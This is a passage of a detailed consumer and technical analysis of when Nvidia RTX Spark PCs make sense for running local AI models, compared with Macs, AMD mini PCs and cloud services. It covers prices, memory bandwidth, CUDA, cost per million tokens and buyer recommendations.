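Linking two machines can also speed up a model that fits on one, because each machine then fetches only half of the parameters. If they split every layer of Llama 3.1 70B between them, they have to combine their results twice in each of its 80 layers. Each machine sends 8,192 two-byte numbers every time, which adds up to 2.6MB per token.

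For the tenant's 13,000-token contract, each machine would send 34GB. Sending that much takes at least 27 seconds over 10-gigabit Ethernet, which is probably longer than the arithmetic takes, but only 1.4 seconds over the ConnectX-7 link. Two RTX Spark desktops can share a model more simply, with half of the layers on each. Very little data then crosses the network, but the machines work on each token one after the other, so a single answer arrives no faster.

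Jon Peddie Research's *if you wanted a supercomputer on your desk* puts the card's price at $1,500 to $2,200 when bought separately, but Dell charges only $311 more for its GB10 desktop than for its RTX Spark one. The GB10 is therefore the better deal for a developer who may want a second machine later. Anyone else would be paying for a card they wouldn't use. Tom's Hardware likewise considers the DGX Spark pricey for people who won't use everything it offers.

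Some buyers may choose based on what is in stock. In late November, ASUS listed its 128GB GB10 desktop, the Ascent GX10, at $5,999, a dollar less than Microsoft's Dev Box, but the Ascent had sold out. The only 128GB GB10 machine that Voltgrid News found in stock was Dell's, which cost $1,901 more than the Dev Box.

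## When does an RTX Spark PC make sense against a Mac, an AMD machine or the cloud?

An RTX Spark PC makes most sense for someone who needs CUDA, Windows and a lot of memory in one laptop. It rarely saves money over the cloud, because few people run a model for enough hours to recover the purchase price. Among machines that can hold large models, AMD mini PCs cost the least and Apple's best Mac Studios generate text the fastest.

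### What the rivals cost

Most of these US prices date from October and November 2026. For the gaming laptop, the table counts only the graphics card's own memory.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface Laptop Ultra (RTX Spark) | 32GB | About 300GB/s | $3,299.99 | $103 |
| Surface Laptop Ultra (RTX Spark) | 128GB | About 300GB/s | $5,899.99 | $46 |
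| MacBook Pro 14, M6 | 16GB | 153GB/s | $1,999 | $125 |
| MacBook Pro 16, M5 Max, 8TB storage | 128GB | 614GB/s | $10,149 (July) | $79 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 36GB | Up to 614GB/s | $2,499 | $69 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 96GB | 1,200GB/s | $6,799 | $71 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256GB | 1,200GB/s | $10,799 | $42 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512GB | 1,200GB/s | $22,299 | $44 |
| Mini PC, AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128GB | 256GB/s | $3,499.99 | $27 |
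| Gaming laptop, RTX 5070 Ti | 12GB | 672GB/s | About $2,600 | $217 |

The AMD price comes from Voltgrid News. AMD has also designed its own mini PC, the Ryzen AI Halo, which Tom's Hardware calls essentially a carbon copy of the DGX Spark.

Only Apple's expensive chips have high memory bandwidth. The ordinary M6 has about half the bandwidth of RTX Spark, and *MacBook Pro (M6, 2026)* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that only the 24GB and 32GB versions get the faster 170GB/s memory.

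The $10,149 MacBook in the table (Sohail, *An M5 Max MacBook Pro Price Observer Noticed That Apple Hiked*, 2026) has a very large drive. Apple charges $7,500 to go from 1TB to 16TB in a Mac Studio, or $500 per terabyte. At that rate, the same MacBook with 2TB would probably cost about $7,000, roughly $1,100 more than the 128GB Surface, and it has twice the bandwidth. In late October Apple announced a thinner MacBook Pro with an OLED touchscreen, starting at $2,899 (MacRumors, *Apple Announces OLED MacBook Pro With Touch Display*, 2026).

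The price of the 512GB Mac Studio comes from Miller (2026), *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. The 256GB price is an estimate. T3's *New Apple Mac Studio goes straight to M5 Max and M5 Ultra* gave a top price of $18,299 in August for a machine with 256GB of memory and 16TB of storage, the most a customer could order then. Subtracting the $7,500 for the larger drive leaves $10,799. The estimate fits with Pandey (2026), *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*, which reports that two 256GB machines cost less than one with 512GB.

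On these figures, Apple charges $25 per gigabyte to upgrade from 96GB to 256GB of memory, close to Microsoft's $23, but about $45 per gigabyte to go from 256GB to 512GB. The 512GB upgrade costs about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as it did in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*.

The memory shortage has raised everyone's prices, though not equally. Apple raised the price of every Mac on June 25 and blamed demand from AI (Ortutay, 2026, *Apple blames inflationary effect of AI for price hikes*). The cheapest 14-inch MacBook Pro with an M5 Max went from $3,599 to $4,099 (EveryMac, 2026, *June 2026 Apple Price Hikes*).

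The prices of Nvidia's small Linux desktops rose far more. Early in 2026, the 128GB ASUS Ascent GX10 and comparable AMD machines sold for about $3,000, and Tom's Hardware said it would take the ASUS "any day". By late November ASUS was asking $5,999 for the Ascent, about $2,500 more than a comparable AMD machine. The choice is much harder at that price difference, and a recommendation made when the prices were similar doesn't settle it.

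### What CUDA is worth to a developer

Most AI researchers write their programs with PyTorch, a free software library. For each operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, PyTorch calls a small routine, called a kernel, written for the computer's chip. Nvidia's chips have kernels for nearly every operation, and people who invent a faster method usually write it first for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. If a kernel is missing on a Mac, the program stops with an error or runs that step on the slower main processor. The developer can rewrite the code for MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, but that takes time.

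AMD's equivalent of CUDA is ROCm. Tom's Hardware found it less mature and less stable than CUDA, at least on Linux, despite recent improvements.

Microsoft's 128GB RTX Spark desktop costs $2,500 more than the AMD mini PC. If a developer's time is worth $75 an hour, the difference equals about 33 hours of work, or 11 hours a year for three years. Someone who tries new research code every week could easily lose that much time to missing kernels on the AMD machine. A hobbyist who enjoys solving such problems may prefer the cheaper AMD machine.

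The $2,500 also buys speed. RTX Spark has only 17% more memory bandwidth than the AMD chip, but in tests the closely related DGX Spark generated images four times as fast.

The best argument against buying a computer for CUDA is that a developer can work on a Mac or an AMD machine and rent an Nvidia server for the few programs that need one. This works well for occasional jobs but badly for someone who changes a line of code and reruns the program fifty times a day.

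CUDA matters little to people who only run finished models, because Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp also support Apple's chips. Raschka's *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development* found that a DGX Spark and a Mac mini with an M4 Pro chip ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at about the same speed in Ollama. This is expected, since the two machines have the same memory bandwidth.

### What Apple's bandwidth is worth

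With the dense 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, an RTX Spark PC needs at least 10 minutes 40 seconds to generate 5,000 reasoning tokens and a 500-token summary. The minimum is 5 minutes 14 seconds on an M5 Max and 2 minutes 40 seconds on an M5 Ultra. Real times are longer on all three, but the ratios should be similar.

The 96GB M5 Ultra is a strong rival for someone who mainly generates text at a desk. It costs $799 more than Microsoft's RTX Spark desktop and has four times the bandwidth but 32GB less memory. A Mac Studio with an M5 Max and 128GB would be closer in price. If Apple charges $25 per gigabyte for memory in that model too, the machine would cost about $5,000, plus a few hundred dollars for a drive as large as Microsoft's.

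Macs used to be slow at reading long prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The M5 chips have extra circuits for this arithmetic in every graphics core, and Apple (2026) says an M5 Max reads prompts up to 3.9 times as fast as an M4 Max. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* compared an M5 Ultra with a GB10 desktop on a benchmark of agent work that consists mostly of reading. Such a test should suit Nvidia's design, yet the reviewer thought it would be "extremely difficult" for the GB10 to win because the M5 Ultra's graphics processor is so much bigger.

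The wait may put some buyers off. Tom's Hardware gave delivery times of 13 to 15 weeks for the M5 Ultra.

Macs can also hold models that no RTX Spark PC can. Apple supports linking Mac Studios over their Thunderbolt ports, and three 512GB machines, costing $66,897 in total, would have just enough memory for Kimi K3.1 Pro at four bits per parameter. Apple says that four linked Mac Studios run a model up to three times as fast as one.

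A GeForce laptop's graphics memory is more than twice as fast as RTX Spark's, but Qwen3.8 27B does not fit in its 12GB.

### What a million tokens costs on the laptop

Local tokens aren't free, because the buyer has paid for them in advance. The cost of each one depends on how many the machine writes before she replaces it:

Cost per million tokens = (purchase price + electricity) ÷ millions of tokens written

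The estimate below uses the cheapest Surface that can hold Qwen3.8 27B, the 32GB version at $3,299.99, and assumes the laptop lasts three years and is worth nothing afterwards. It draws 100 watts while working, and electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.

StorageReview measured 13.1 tokens a second for Qwen3.8 27B on a desktop with the larger N1X. Nvidia measured 97 tokens a second for Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on a 128GB Surface. The cheaper Surface may be slightly slower.

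| Time spent writing each day | Electricity over three years | Cost per million tokens, Qwen3.8 27B | Cost per million tokens, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes (light use) | $5 | $256 | $35 |
| 2 hours (moderate use) | $39 | $32 | $4.37 |
| 24 hours (constant use) | $473 | $3.04 | $0.41 |

Cloud companies charge different prices for the same open-weight model. This comparison uses assumed prices of $2 per million tokens written and 30 cents per million tokens read, which a buyer can replace with the current prices of the company she would use. Some services offer open models free of charge, according to Starry Hope's *The DGX Spark and the Reality of Local AI Hardware in 2026*, so light use may cost nothing.

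At $2 per million tokens, the light user's 13 million tokens would cost $26 over three years. The moderate user would pay $207. Even someone who ran Qwen3.8 27B around the clock would pay about $2,500 in the cloud, compared with nearly $3,800 for the laptop and its electricity.

The mixture-of-experts model does much better. At a cloud price of $2 per million tokens, the laptop would pay for itself if it generated text for about four and a half hours a day. But such models are also cheaper to run in a data center. If the cloud price were 50 cents, the laptop would have to generate text for 19 hours a day.

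These figures leave out what the cloud company charges for reading. The tenant's question about her rent involved reading 22,000 tokens and writing 3,000, which would cost about 1.3 cents in the cloud. To recover the price of the laptop, she would have to ask about 267 such questions a day for three years. Each would take the laptop nearly four and a half minutes, so it would be busy for almost 20 hours a day.

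### Which assumption matters most

The number of tokens matters far more than anything else. The table starts from moderate use of Qwen3.8 27B and changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| None | $32.33 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $32.71 |
| The laptop lasts five years | $19.55 |
| The buyer would otherwise have bought a $1,599 laptop | $16.85 |
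| She runs Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B instead | $4.37 |
| The model writes around the clock | $3.04 |

The fourth row is probably the fairest for many people, since they need a laptop anyway and spend only the extra $1,700 on local AI. An artist who would have bought an RTX Spark machine anyway for her 3D work can count only the electricity, which costs 38 cents per million tokens with Qwen3.8 27B and 5 cents with the mixture-of-experts model.

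Running several requests at once also helps. StorageReview's desktop generated a total of 40 tokens a second with eight requests at a time. With enough memory, that would cut the cost of constant use to about a dollar.

### What if cloud prices keep falling?

A laptop buyer pays nearly the whole cost on the first day, while a cloud customer benefits from each price cut. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $2 price would fall to 15 cents after a year and about one cent after two. It would average 26 cents over three years, which is less than the cost of the electricity alone when the laptop generates a million tokens with Qwen3.8 27B.

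The fall in cloud prices makes the laptop more expensive than the cloud even in the case that most favors the laptop, constant use of the mixture-of-experts model. Local tokens then cost 41 cents per million, which is far less than a cloud price that stays at $2 but more than the average of 26 cents that results from the fall. If cloud prices only halved every year, they would average 84 cents and the laptop would still be cheaper.

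But Epoch AI's figure probably overstates the cloud's advantage. It tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score, and that cost can fall when people switch to a newer, smaller model. A laptop owner can often download a newer model too, and a smaller one will also run faster on the laptop. The price of any one model should fall more slowly than 13-fold a year.

### Compared with a monthly subscription

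Many people would compare the laptop with a subscription to a stronger cloud model. At $20 a month, three years of a subscription cost $720, less than a quarter of the price of the 32GB Surface. Microsoft charges $2,200 to go from 32GB to 128GB, which would pay for more than nine years of the subscription.

The laptop compares better with the expensive plans for heavy users. A $200-a-month subscription costs $7,200 over three years, more than the 128GB Surface. But the best model that fits on that Surface is probably at least eight months behind the best cloud models. A programmer who cancels her subscription therefore saves money but gets worse help, and if she keeps the subscription for hard problems, she pays for both it and the laptop.

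A plan that combined the two might suit her better. In June the market research firm IDC (2026) described a plan that would use local tokens for simple jobs and cloud tokens for difficult ones, and noted that no leading model company had offered it. IDC argued that until one does, local AI will depend on open models, which will probably always trail the best.

### Reasons that do not depend on cost

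**Confidential data.** If a contract or a professional rule forbids a lawyer to upload her client's files, she has a good reason to buy a local machine, whatever cloud tokens cost. A Mac or an AMD mini PC would keep the files just as private as an RTX Spark PC. For ordinary office work, many cloud companies offer business customers contracts that limit how long they keep data, and that is often enough.

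An RTX Spark laptop could make sense for a geologist working offline at a remote site, who can't use a cloud model. The geologist would also need a source of electricity, since constant use drains the battery in little more than an hour. Most people are offline for only a few hours at a time, and a small model on an ordinary laptop may be enough for a flight.

**Freedom to modify a model.** The owner can train an open-weight model further on her own examples. Full training needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 432GB for a 27-billion-parameter model, which is far more than an RTX Spark PC has. A method called LoRA needs much less memory because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of new ones.

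One of the model's tables has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67 million parameters. LoRA adds two narrow tables, one of 8,192 by 16 and the other of 16 by 8,192. The program multiplies these together to get a table the size of the original, then adds the result to the original. The two narrow tables contain only 262,144 parameters, or 0.4% as many as the original. The original parameters can stay in a four-bit format, so the whole job may fit on a 64GB machine.

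Training on 10 million tokens this way would take at least three hours at 100 teraflops, the speed EXO gave for the DGX Spark, and longer on a laptop with less power. A developer could do the same on a rented server and download the result. Buying the hardware makes sense if she trains models often or can't upload the examples.

Another advantage of a local copy is that nobody else can change it. Cloud companies update and retire their models, which is a nuisance for a scientist who has to repeat an analysis two years later. She can find another company that hosts the same open-weight model, but only the copy on her own disk is certain to stay available.

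### Who gains, and who does not

Developers who write software for Nvidia's servers gain the most, especially if they travel and need Windows. The 128GB Surface lets them test large models with the same tools they use at work, which no Mac or AMD laptop does. IDC expected most buyers of fully equipped machines to be developers or creative professionals. For a developer who works at one desk and is happy with Linux, a GB10 machine is worth pricing first.

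3D artists whose scenes are too big for an ordinary graphics card also have good reason to buy an RTX Spark PC, because they use the memory even when no language model is running. So do people who would spend $2,600 to $3,300 on a powerful laptop for creative work anyway, since they get a useful local model for little extra money if they choose at least 32GB of memory.

Someone who handles confidential documents benefits from running models locally. At a desk, the AMD mini PC holds the same models as the 128GB Surface for $2,400 less and generates text only about 15% more slowly, though it takes longer to process long files. If speed matters more than price, the M5 Ultra is better. For travel, the choice between the Surface and a MacBook Pro with an M5 Max should depend mostly on which programs they already use. Tom's Guide's *I’ve been living with Nvidia’s RTX Spark for a week* calls RTX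 Spark "not a MacBook Pro killer".

People who mainly play games are better off with a GeForce laptop, which costs about the same and runs more games. For programmers who want the best coding help available, a paid cloud model is a better choice.

The tenant, who has a twenty-page contract and a question every few weeks, shouldn't buy an RTX Spark PC for AI. A free or cheap cloud model will give her better answers, and if she would rather not upload the contract, she can try a small open-weight model on the laptop she already owns.
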